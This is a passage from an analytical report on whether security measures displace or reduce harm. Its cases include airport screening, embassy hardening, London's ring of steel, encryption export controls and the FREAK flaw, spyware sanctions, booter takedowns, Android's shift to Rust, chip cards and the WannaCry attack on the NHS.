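The five airport studies are also not fully independent. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of them, and four drew on versions of the same chronology of attacks, so the studies don't amount to five separate confirmations that terrorists switched.

Even an accurate count of attacks is a poor measure of harm. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, the four hijackings on 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all transnational terrorist attacks from 1988 to 2000 combined. If airport security prevented one such hijacking but led terrorists to carry out several kidnappings instead, the number of attacks would rise even though hundreds of lives would be saved.

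The five studies use no data from after 1996, and CrimeSolutions cautions that the results may not apply to airports today. The studies measured what happened when airports went from little screening to some, so they can't show how much another scanner adds at an airport that already screens everyone. Attackers have also had decades to look for ways past metal detectors, such as plastic guns and flammable liquids.

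The burden on travellers is easier to measure. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used differences in when American airports began screening baggage to estimate that screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall, and by about 9 percent on flights from the 50 busiest airports.

Hardening aircraft may have moved some of the danger to airport terminals. Duchesneau argues in *Airport attacks* that it transferred considerable risk to airports, which have to stay partly open to the public. But he also reports that attacks on airports have continued steadily since the 1970s. If many would-be hijackers had turned to terminals, those attacks should have increased.

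### Embassies

Governments had fewer embassies than airliners to protect, but attackers could wait for staff to leave. Enders and Sandler found that fortifying US embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. Gaibulloev and Sandler explain that the victims were diplomatic staff outside the protected compounds. Other attackers used massive truck bombs whose blasts reached past embassy walls.

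Whether this shift from barricade missions to assassinations reduced harm depends on how the attacks ended. A barricade mission can endanger everyone in a building, but hostages often survive, whereas a successful assassination usually kills one person. The Campbell review found no significant effect of embassy protection on attacks and no clear pattern in which kinds rose or fell.

According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), the criminologists Henda Hsu and David McDowall found that attacks that caused casualties did not become more common against aviation and US diplomatic targets after governments hardened them. They studied attacks from 1970 to 2001 to test the worry that fortification leads attackers to use more force.

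That is reassuring about the typical attack but less so about the worst, because by this measure an attack that wounds one guard counts the same as the 1998 truck bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed more than 200 people.

### London's cordon

Protecting a whole district raises the same problem on a larger scale. In April 1992 the IRA exploded a van bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London, the capital's old financial district, killing three people and injuring more than 90. An Irish government note in the National Archives of Ireland (1993) gives a first damage estimate of £800 million, later cut to about £350 million. A year later the IRA detonated another bomb nearby, at Bishopsgate. The note suggests that people may have played down the cost of the second bombing for fear of encouraging the IRA to return.

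In July 1993 the City of London closed 18 roads and set up eight checkpoints, forming a cordon that became known as the "ring of steel". It later included the first cameras that could read number plates automatically. In the cordon's first week, Baillieu (1993), in *City cordon an IRA 'victory'*, reported that the transport minister for London doubted it would work and thought a similar scheme in Belfast had failed for 20 years. A senior City official said, "Call it window-dressing but at least something was being done."

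The neighbouring borough of Tower Hamlets was worried about Canary Wharf, the new office district in Docklands, and asked what would stop the bombers from "just moving down the road". On 9 February 1996 the IRA exploded a lorry bomb a quarter of a mile from Canary Wharf, killing two people. The London Museum counts 40 injured, while The Independent's *Dry run for Docklands blast* reported more than a hundred.

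The Docklands bomb looks like displacement, but it doesn't prove that the cordon moved the attack, because the IRA had already tried to bomb Canary Wharf in 1992, before the cordon existed. That attempt failed only because of a faulty detonator, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. The absence of another big bomb in the City doesn't prove that the cordon worked either, because the IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, little more than a year after the checkpoints opened, and kept it until the day of the Docklands bomb.

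The cordon disrupted traffic little at first, but upkeep was a bigger problem. A Home Office minister told Parliament that congestion on one street was lasting beyond the usual peak times, with no significant effect elsewhere (Hansard, 1993). Two decades later, a police commander wrote in City Security Magazine's *City of London's Ring of Steel* that some of the equipment was 20 years old and no longer met national standards. Some cameras were in the wrong place because traffic had changed. The police had plans for a better system but no money to build it.

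Tower Hamlets' complaint also applies to countries. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a model in which one terrorist group threatens two countries. When the first improves its protection, the second becomes the easier target and has to spend more, which in turn pushes the first to spend more again. Both end up spending more on protection than they would if they had decided together. A raid that weakens the terrorist group makes both countries safer, so each is tempted to leave raids to the other. If the model is right, governments acting separately will harden targets too much and do too little to weaken terrorist groups directly.

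### Buildings and crowds

Some protection limits the harm from a bomb even if it deters no one. In Oklahoma City, most victims died because much of the building collapsed after the bomb destroyed its supports. American officials afterwards asked engineers to design federal buildings that would stay up after losing a column, with windows less likely to injure the people inside with broken glass.

A bomber usually can't see how strong a building's frame is, so a stronger frame is less likely than a fence to divert the attacker to another building, but also less likely to make them give up. Major truck bombings are so rare that it is hard to judge from American experience how well stronger frames protect people in a real attack. The case for these designs rests mainly on engineering rather than on a measured fall in deaths.

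Posts and cordons can keep a vehicle bomb away from a building, but many attackers in Europe no longer use vehicle bombs. The urban geographer Jon Coaffee wrote in 2017 that cordons had become largely inadequate as terrorists turned to suicide bombs, mass shootings and driving into crowds. Their targets included shopping streets, hotels and stadiums, which are easy to attack because anyone can enter them, and which a city can't close off without spoiling what people go there for.

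Cities have responded by building barriers into benches, railings and public art, some strong enough to stop a seven-tonne truck travelling at 50 miles an hour. After a terrorist drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016, organisers of a similar market in Birmingham improvised barriers from concrete blocks and wooden crates meant to hold earth. Coaffee reports that some of the crates were empty. These might have deterred an attacker who did not know that, but they would hardly have stopped a truck.

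### How far attackers move

Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to hope that protecting some targets does not simply move attacks to others. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) found displacement in only 26 percent of the cases it reviewed, and where displacement did occur, it usually offset only part of the gain. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating such figures as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement and did not require proof.

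Tighter security does not always move attacks elsewhere. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) examined attacks on American targets from 1994 to 2013. After the security measures that followed September 2001, attacks fell both inside the United States and on American targets abroad. If the measures had merely moved terrorism, attacks abroad should have risen. The researchers argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts, and that only a handful have ever managed to strike in distant countries. Making the United States harder to attack therefore did little to change what the other groups were doing.

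The attacks that remained were more often fatal. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same three researchers found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. Excluding attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41. The share could have risen because there were more fatal attacks or because there were fewer minor ones, which better security may stop most easily.

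Gaibulloev and Sandler take a less favourable view of the same period, citing studies in which tighter borders after 2001 moved transnational attacks from North America and Europe to the Middle East, Africa and Asia. However, researchers have no good figures on how much each country spent on protection, so they infer from the timing that tighter borders moved the attacks. The wars that followed 2001 are another possible cause. Of 52 religious terrorist groups that formed between 2001 and 2006, 23 emerged in Iraq after the invasion, and those that formed to fight there were not displaced from North America or Europe.

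Attackers are more likely to switch targets when softer ones are nearby. *Target Hardening and Non-State Armed Groups' Target Selection* (Onder, 2024) examines armed groups that fought inside India between 2004 and 2016. When the government hardened their usual targets, the groups turned to softer ones, including civilians. They attacked soft targets less often when more of their attacks on hard targets had succeeded. Unlike most of the foreign groups in the American study, these groups could change targets without crossing a border or learning a new skill.

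### When protection gives a net gain

Leaving aside its cost, protection reduces harm overall if

H > d × h

where H is the harm that the original attack would have done, d is the chance that a deterred attacker attacks in another way or place, and h is the harm done by that second attack. Protection can therefore be worthwhile even if every attacker switches, as long as the next choice does much less harm. It can also backfire when few of them switch, if those few turn to something far worse.

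Airliners pass this test more clearly now than they did in 1973, when a hijacking was usually a form of hostage-taking. The hijackings of September 2001 killed an average of about 750 people each, so a deterred hijacker would need an exceptionally destructive alternative to do as much harm. Screening also covers nearly all airline passengers at a limited number of checkpoints, which leaves few unprotected airliners to attack instead.

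A financial district may also justify protection if its buildings are unusually costly to repair or the country depends on them, though people in the next borough have good reason to object if attacks could move there. Fortifying one office block among hundreds like it mostly changes which block a bomber chooses, unless the protection also makes the bomber likely to give up.

Crowded streets are the hardest places to protect, because a driver who finds concrete blocks around one market can look for another crowd a few streets away and do about as much harm there. No city can put barriers around every crowd, but they may still be worth having at the few events where a single truck could kill the most people.

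## Did restricting encryption and hacking tools make computers safer?

Restricting encryption made computers less safe, because encryption is mainly used for protection. American export limits kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products in the 1990s, and the weak encryption that companies shipped instead still put more than a third of trusted web servers at risk in 2015. Governments have had somewhat more success against particular sellers of spyware, hacking tools and paid attacks, but the falls in attacks that researchers have measured lasted only weeks.

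Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A shop that encrypts its customers' card numbers is hardening a target, but police forces and spy agencies see the same software as a capability that helps criminals and foreign armies hide. Limiting encryption to restrict that capability therefore also prevents people from protecting themselves, whereas limiting fertiliser does not.

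### The case for keeping encryption weak

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed an arms-export licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use any encryption within the country. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's control in 1996 and loosened the rules in 2000, according to the timeline in *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

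The main limit on exports was the length of the key. Companies could easily export a mass-market product only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. The American version of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. Browsers also used a method called RSA to exchange keys, for which the export limit was 512 bits. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), the aim was encryption strong enough for everyday use that the US government could still break.

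The American government had a good case for restricting encryption. Its intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, and the police depended on court-approved wiretaps to investigate organised crime and terrorism. Strong encryption, unlike a locked door, keeps out even officers with a warrant. The controls did not have to be perfect, because most people use whatever security comes with their phone or browser. Weak encryption in popular products would keep most foreign traffic readable even if a careful spy found something better, and one careless member could expose a whole conspiracy. Even a few years' delay was valuable, because no government could recall strong encryption after it had spread.

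In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise for telephones, the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it with 80-bit keys, far stronger than the export limit allowed. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority to listen to a call could obtain both halves. The government hoped its own purchases would make the chip a standard, but private buyers could choose something else.

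That freedom was Clipper's main weakness. Neither criminals nor foreign customers had a reason to choose a telephone whose encryption keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking police access. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

### How the controls came apart

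Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people around the world were using the program, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed the copies they already had.

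People also got around the rules by printing code in books, which the rules did not cover. MIT Press published PGP's source code on paper in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of a newer release back into a computer. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book that contained encryption code but not a disk with the same code on it. Officials could reasonably answer that a disk is quicker to use, though the difference was only a few days' work for anyone with a scanner.

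Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules violated the Constitution. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before they could decide. The case put pressure on the government, but no final ruling barred it from requiring licenses for encryption code.

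Companies also applied pressure because they were losing foreign customers who could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. From January 2000, American companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review.

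The controls may still have achieved part of what the government wanted, because weak encryption remained common in mass-market software for most of the 1990s. How much intelligence this produced is secret. The best outside judgement comes from a National Research Council committee, most of whose members received classified briefings. It concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Kapoor and Narayanan note in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

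### Weak keys that outlasted the law

The export limits also did damage long after the government lifted them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a method of encryption. In the 1990s the designers of this procedure included weak "export" methods to comply with American law. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that many website operators left these methods switched on after the limits ended so that old software could still connect. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested them.

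In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick both computers into using a 512-bit export key. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian 2016) reports that breaking such a key cost about $100 by then. After breaking the key, the attacker could read or change what passed between the user and the website.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the whole internet to see how many servers still accepted the weak keys. In the week after the announcement, the share fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent among secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust, and from 26.3 to 11.8 percent among all secure web servers. Among the million most popular sites, however, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. Sites that still accepted the weak keys included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange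 Commission and several banks.

Two months later researchers announced Logjam, a similar flaw in Diffie-Hellman, another way of exchanging keys. It affected 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular, or about 45,000 sites. Of these, 92 percent used one of two publicly known prime numbers. After a week of calculations for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in about a minute. The restrictions had kept encryption weak enough for a government with large computers to break, and twenty years later a university team could break it too.

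A third flaw, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It relied on an obsolete system from 1995, including its export keys, and exposed a third of all secure web servers, including some that used modern encryption for their normal connections. Adrian found that 28 percent were still exposed more than three weeks later.

These shares measure how many sites an attacker could have targeted, not how many attacks took place. To exploit FREAK, an attacker also had to intercept the connection between the website and a user whose browser had the flaw. In the days after the announcement, about 18 percent of page loads on the researchers' test site came from vulnerable browsers, though the visitors were not a representative sample. Nobody has estimated the harm from actual attacks.

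FREAK became public less than two weeks before an election in New South Wales, Australia, in which people could vote online. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that the voting site relied on an outside server that still accepted export keys, so an attacker could have tampered with the connection.

The law was partly to blame, but programmers also made mistakes in several browsers, and website operators kept encryption methods that nobody needed. Neither mistake would have mattered in the same way if the weak keys had never existed. Adrian points out that engineers were drafting the relevant standard while Bernstein's case was in court, and argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had already lifted its rules. He adds that the internet is too international for the strength of users' encryption to depend on their nationality.

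### The attempt to control intrusion software

By 2013 many governments were more worried about software for breaking into computers. Journalists and human-rights researchers had found that repressive governments were using European surveillance products against dissidents. Britain and France proposed new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need export licences. The members adopted the controls in December 2013, and each country then had to write them into its own law.

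The drafters tried to spare security researchers. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver or communicate with it, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the details to the company that made the product. Sending those details to a company or colleague abroad is an export. Firms that test their clients' security by breaking in also use products that fit the definition.

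In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export anything it covered to any country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. Officials replied that they did not mean to restrict research into flaws, but the draft covered technical data for developing intrusion software, and researchers could not easily tell the two apart. That year Hewlett-Packard also withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest that gave researchers prizes for finding flaws in phones, because of uncertainty about Japan's version of the rules.

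The Commerce Department abandoned the draft, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Exporters can now send most of the controlled products to most countries without a licence. They still need one for many government customers in countries that the United States considers a security concern, and whenever they have reason to know that the buyer will break into computers without permission.

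The United States took more than eight years to put into force a control that does not restrict most defensive work. The later version is much better because it depends on who the buyer is and what they intend, as well as on what the product can do. No good measurement shows whether it has reduced abuse.

Experience elsewhere suggests that even a well-drafted licensing system can stop a sale only if the government issuing the licences wants to stop it. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan company whose customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia, a broad export licence under the new rules and revoked it only in 2016. Israel is not a member of the arrangement but copies its lists, and its defence ministry approved the exports of NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware.

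A broad control on ordinary flaw-finding tools could have made computers less safe. Kapoor and Narayanan describe programs that anyone can download and that have long found vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match. They argue that such tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because a company has deeper access to its own systems than an intruder does. If so, keeping the tools from everyone would have left more flaws for attackers to find.

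### Spyware firms and stolen copies

The United States has since acted against individual spyware companies. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them with technology without a licence. It added Intellexa and Cytrox, the firms behind the Predator spyware, in July 2023. The Treasury went further in March 2024, imposing financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder and several related companies.

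These measures avoid the problem that made the 2015 draft fail, since a researcher who has no dealings with NSO can ignore them. They also seem to have hurt the companies. L3Harris, an American defence contractor, dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. But NSO was already deep in debt when the government listed it, and lawsuits by Apple and WhatsApp put pressure on it at the same time. The security company Recorded Future found new servers for Predator in 2024, after the sanctions, and NSO was still in business when American investors took control of it in October 2025. Spyware victims seldom know they have been attacked, so nobody can count attacks before and after the sanctions.

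Cobalt Strike is a harder case because its makers intend it for defence. Security professionals use the program to imitate an intruder inside a client's network. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling to them, but criminals have long used pirated copies, often to prepare ransomware attacks. In these attacks, they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft linked pirated copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health-care organisations in more than 19 countries.

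In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an association of health-care organisations obtained an American court order that let them disrupt the servers criminals used to control the pirated copies. They did not try to restrict the product as a whole. The following year Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week.

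Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it could see had fallen by 80 percent in two years, while paying customers kept their tool. However, Fortra was judging its own programme, and it benefits from less piracy whether or not ransomware attacks fall. The drop in copies does not show that attacks fell, because criminals can use other programs for the same job, some of them free. Microsoft had already seen attackers adopt one of these, Sliver, in 2022.

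### Closing down attacks for hire

The best measurements concern websites called booters. For about $20 a month, a customer can order denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Because booters launch thousands of attacks, researchers can see a change in the number of attacks within weeks.

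Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks with decoy computers that booters mistook for machines they could exploit. They then estimated how many attacks each week would have had without police action. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(expected attacks in week t) = a + b·t + s(t) + c·D(t)

Here a sets the starting level, b is the long-term growth and s(t) adjusts for the season, since attacks rise in school holidays. D(t) is 1 during the weeks after an intervention and 0 otherwise. The proportional change in attacks is e^c − 1. For an FBI operation in December 2018, c was −0.393, which gives a fall of about 32 percent.

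*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of model to four datasets to study two later waves of seizures. The last column below multiplies each fall in attacks by its duration to show how many weeks' worth of attacks the action prevented.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks' worth |
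| Police close the largest booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks' worth |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks' worth |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | At most 2.4 weeks' worth |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | None |

Closing many booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) at once generally worked better than closing one, even the largest. The most effective action was also among the easiest to carry out, as the owner of a forum where booters were sold shut that market after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers lost the place where they compared booters, and a replacement forum attracted fewer than 800 members.

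The figures are less certain than they look in the table, because Collier and colleagues searched for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Webstresser was closed, attacks fell clearly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge.

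Kopp and colleagues' *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) also found that attack traffic fell immediately after the December 2018 operation, though Collier and colleagues describe that fall as smaller. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks recovered from the operation in about six weeks, not ten. They also warn that attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so their estimate for December 2022 is an upper limit.

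That operation was the largest until then, closing 48 booters, about half of those running. Of these, 25 came back, half within 19 hours, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before. The total number of attacks still recovered, partly because new booters opened and the two largest had never closed. When police acted again in May 2023, all 11 booters they closed returned, typically within two days, probably because the less committed operators had already left the business.

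Britain had more success with customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency ran Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds. Many customers had believed that booters were legal, so the adverts could deter them without restricting access.

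### Why a rented attack is easier to restrict than a program

Someone who had a copy of PGP could keep using it without Zimmermann's help, but a booter's customer has to return to the seller for every attack. Police who close the site therefore deny the service to existing customers as well as new ones. Pirated Cobalt Strike falls between these cases because criminals can copy the program freely but need a server on the internet to use it, and a hosting company can switch that server off.

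Customers also have to be able to find a seller. Booters advertised, published their attack totals and, unlike free encryption software, took payments, which gave companies as well as police several ways to interfere. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11 percent of the customers who had used it to pay one large booter switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The booter probably remained profitable, but it lost most of those customers because paying had become inconvenient.

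Foreign supply weakened all of these restrictions to some degree. It made the encryption controls ineffective because customers abroad could buy equally good products from someone else. American police acting against booters could at first rely on American companies. In December 2022, 88 percent of the web addresses they seized had been registered in the United States, but the share had fallen to 69 percent by May 2023. Each seizure gives the remaining operators a reason to move abroad. Even in the first operation, police had to leave one booter to foreign authorities because its address and servers were both outside the United States.

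Restrictions also do much less harm when defenders don't need what is restricted. Booter operators claim to test a website's strength, but companies can get such tests legally, so closing booters deprives almost nobody of protection. But every bank and online shop needs encryption, and security testers need intrusion tools. For tools like these, acting against particular buyers, sellers or stolen copies was better than restricting the technology.

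Even booters, which meet nearly all of these conditions, recovered quickly because a new website is cheap and the customers still wanted attacks. Police have since acted more often, and seized another 27 booters in December 2024. If every operation prevented about three weeks' worth of attacks, as the FBI's did in 2018 on the more generous estimate, four operations a year would prevent about a quarter of attacks. The result from May 2023 suggests that operations so close together would achieve less, unless police could also catch the people running the booters or deter their customers.

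## What did more secure software and faster patching achieve?

More secure software has sharply reduced some kinds of attack with little burden on legitimate users. Patches have a more mixed record because a patch protects only the computers it is installed on. When the WannaCry attack hit England's health service in 2017, most of the infected computers lacked a patch that had been available for two months and would have protected them. Many organisations still take more than a month to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

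### The worms of 2001 to 2004

A worm is a program that spreads itself over a network without anyone opening a file. In the early 2000s, several worms disrupted banks, airlines and government offices around the world. The four in the table all used flaws that Microsoft had already patched.

| Worm | Microsoft's patch | Worm appeared | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 13 July 2001 | 25 |
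| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 |

The Slammer worm reached about 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Nobody could have installed a patch in that time, so the only owners who escaped were those who had already patched or whose firewalls, which filter out unwanted connections, blocked the worm.

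Governments did not respond to cyberattacks by limiting who could own a computer or go online. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as a success for resilience, though they admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think it plausible that government action to improve security would have reduced the harm.

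Most of the response came from Microsoft. In January 2002 Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features, and Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for several weeks to train its programmers and search old code for flaws. In October 2003 it began publishing patches on a fixed day each month. A major update to Windows XP in August 2004 prompted owners to turn on automatic updates and made it harder for an attacker to run code inserted into a computer's memory. It also turned on the firewall that Windows XP had included since 2001. Microsoft had shipped the firewall turned off, and few owners had changed the setting.

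Large worms became rarer after 2004, although Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, again using a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Microsoft deserves only part of the credit for the decline. Many households were buying routers that blocked incoming connections, and criminals who wanted money had good reason to prefer infections that went unnoticed.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

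Before a flaw can be patched, someone has to find it. Researchers who find one usually tell the software's maker in private and keep quiet for an agreed time, often 90 days. The maker checks the report, repairs the code, tests the repair and publishes a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to learn of the patch, find the affected machines, check that the new version will not break anything and install it. Installing it may mean switching off a system that people are using.

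Each step in patching can cause delay. Software makers now receive more machine-written reports of flaws than people can check. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames this backlog for the closure of some programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer program. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Users who delay installing the patch may therefore be in more danger than before its release.

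The time for which a computer is exposed to attack has two parts:

exposed days = (P − A) + (I − P)

A is the day attackers first use the flaw, P is the day the maker publishes a patch, and I is the day the owner installs it. For Sasser, P − A was −17, so anyone who installed the patch within 17 days was never exposed. If attackers start a week before the patch appears, even an owner who installs it immediately has been exposed for a week. Faster installation can shorten only the time from P to I, which is a good reason to write software with fewer flaws.

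### Fewer flaws in Android

Google has reduced memory-safety flaws in Android, its operating system for phones. These flaws are among the most dangerous kinds because they let an attacker read or change parts of a device's memory that a program should not touch. C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, rely on programmers to avoid such mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

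By Google's count, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. Google wrote more of its new code in safer languages and kept repairing the old code, without rewriting the whole system.

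Google estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. It has found one in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is newer and researchers have had less time to search it. But even if Google had missed another 99 flaws, the Rust code would have 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

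The safer language also seems to have saved work. Vander Stoep found that programmers had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and that reviewing Rust code took about 25 percent less time. Most security measures make legitimate users give something up, but this one apparently did not, at least after Google's programmers had learned Rust.

These figures count flaws, and nobody has shown how many fewer phones attackers broke into as a result. Attackers can also deceive people instead of exploiting code. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that deceptive emails accounted for only 6 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. Email filters had improved, and attackers had turned to deceptive phone calls, which accounted for 11 percent.

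### Chip cards

Payment cards are a useful comparison because banks count their losses from each kind of fraud. The magnetic stripe on an old card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key, which stays inside the card, to create a new code for each purchase. Britain switched to chip cards in the mid-2000s, and its card industry reported the following losses.

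| Losses in £ million | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 | 37 |
| Purchases online, by phone or by post | 151 | 328 | 221 | 432 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 | 618 |

In 2008 the chips would have looked like a failure, because British cards still had magnetic stripes, and criminals copied these and used them in countries whose shops did not yet read chips. Counterfeit fraud fell steeply only after more countries had switched to chips and banks had become better at spotting suspicious payments. A protection that covers one country can take years to show its value if attackers can easily move to another.

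Counterfeit fraud then stayed low, while fraud in remote purchases, which don't use the chip, rose to nearly three times its 2004 level. Some of this growth probably came from criminals switching away from counterfeiting, but online shopping was also growing quickly and would have attracted thieves anyway. Total losses were higher in 2016 than in 2004, but Britons were also spending far more on their cards. Relative to spending, fraud fell from about 12p per £100 in 2008 to about 8p in 2016.

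### WannaCry

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the US National Security Agency. One of them used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The agency had failed to keep this capability to itself, but Microsoft had already patched the flaw in March.

On 12 May 2017, about two months after the patch, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demand payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by the body that audits public spending in Britain, describes what happened to the National Health Service (NHS) in England:

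- Of 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, at least 80 had their work disrupted. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices, and the other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution.
- It also infected 595 family doctors' practices.
- The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including at least 139 urgent ones for patients who might have cancer.
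- Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

The trusts reported no harm to patients, and no part of the NHS paid the ransom. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch the worm off that evening.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told trusts to install it, but it had no power to make them do so and no formal way to check whether they had. All 88 trusts whose security it had already inspected had failed the inspection.

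The head of the National Audit Office said the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice," according to *NHS cyber attack*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. That is fair for the Windows 7 computers, but less so for the about 5 percent of NHS equipment that ran the older Windows XP, because Microsoft issued a public patch for XP only after the attack began. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and hospitals could not update these themselves. The National Audit Office reports that the scanners' makers often gave poor support.

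A hospital that can't patch a machine can still make it harder to reach. Properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out whether or not a trust had installed the patch. Staff could also have disconnected the old scanners from the rest of the network, though this would have meant more work by hand.

### Attackers have become faster

Defenders now tend to have less time to patch than the two months the NHS had in 2017. In 2018, attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and in 2025 it was about seven days before, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and a few long-running secret attacks can lower them considerably.

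Another security company, Rapid7, counts from the day a flaw becomes public. It tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026 and found that attacks began an average of three days after disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

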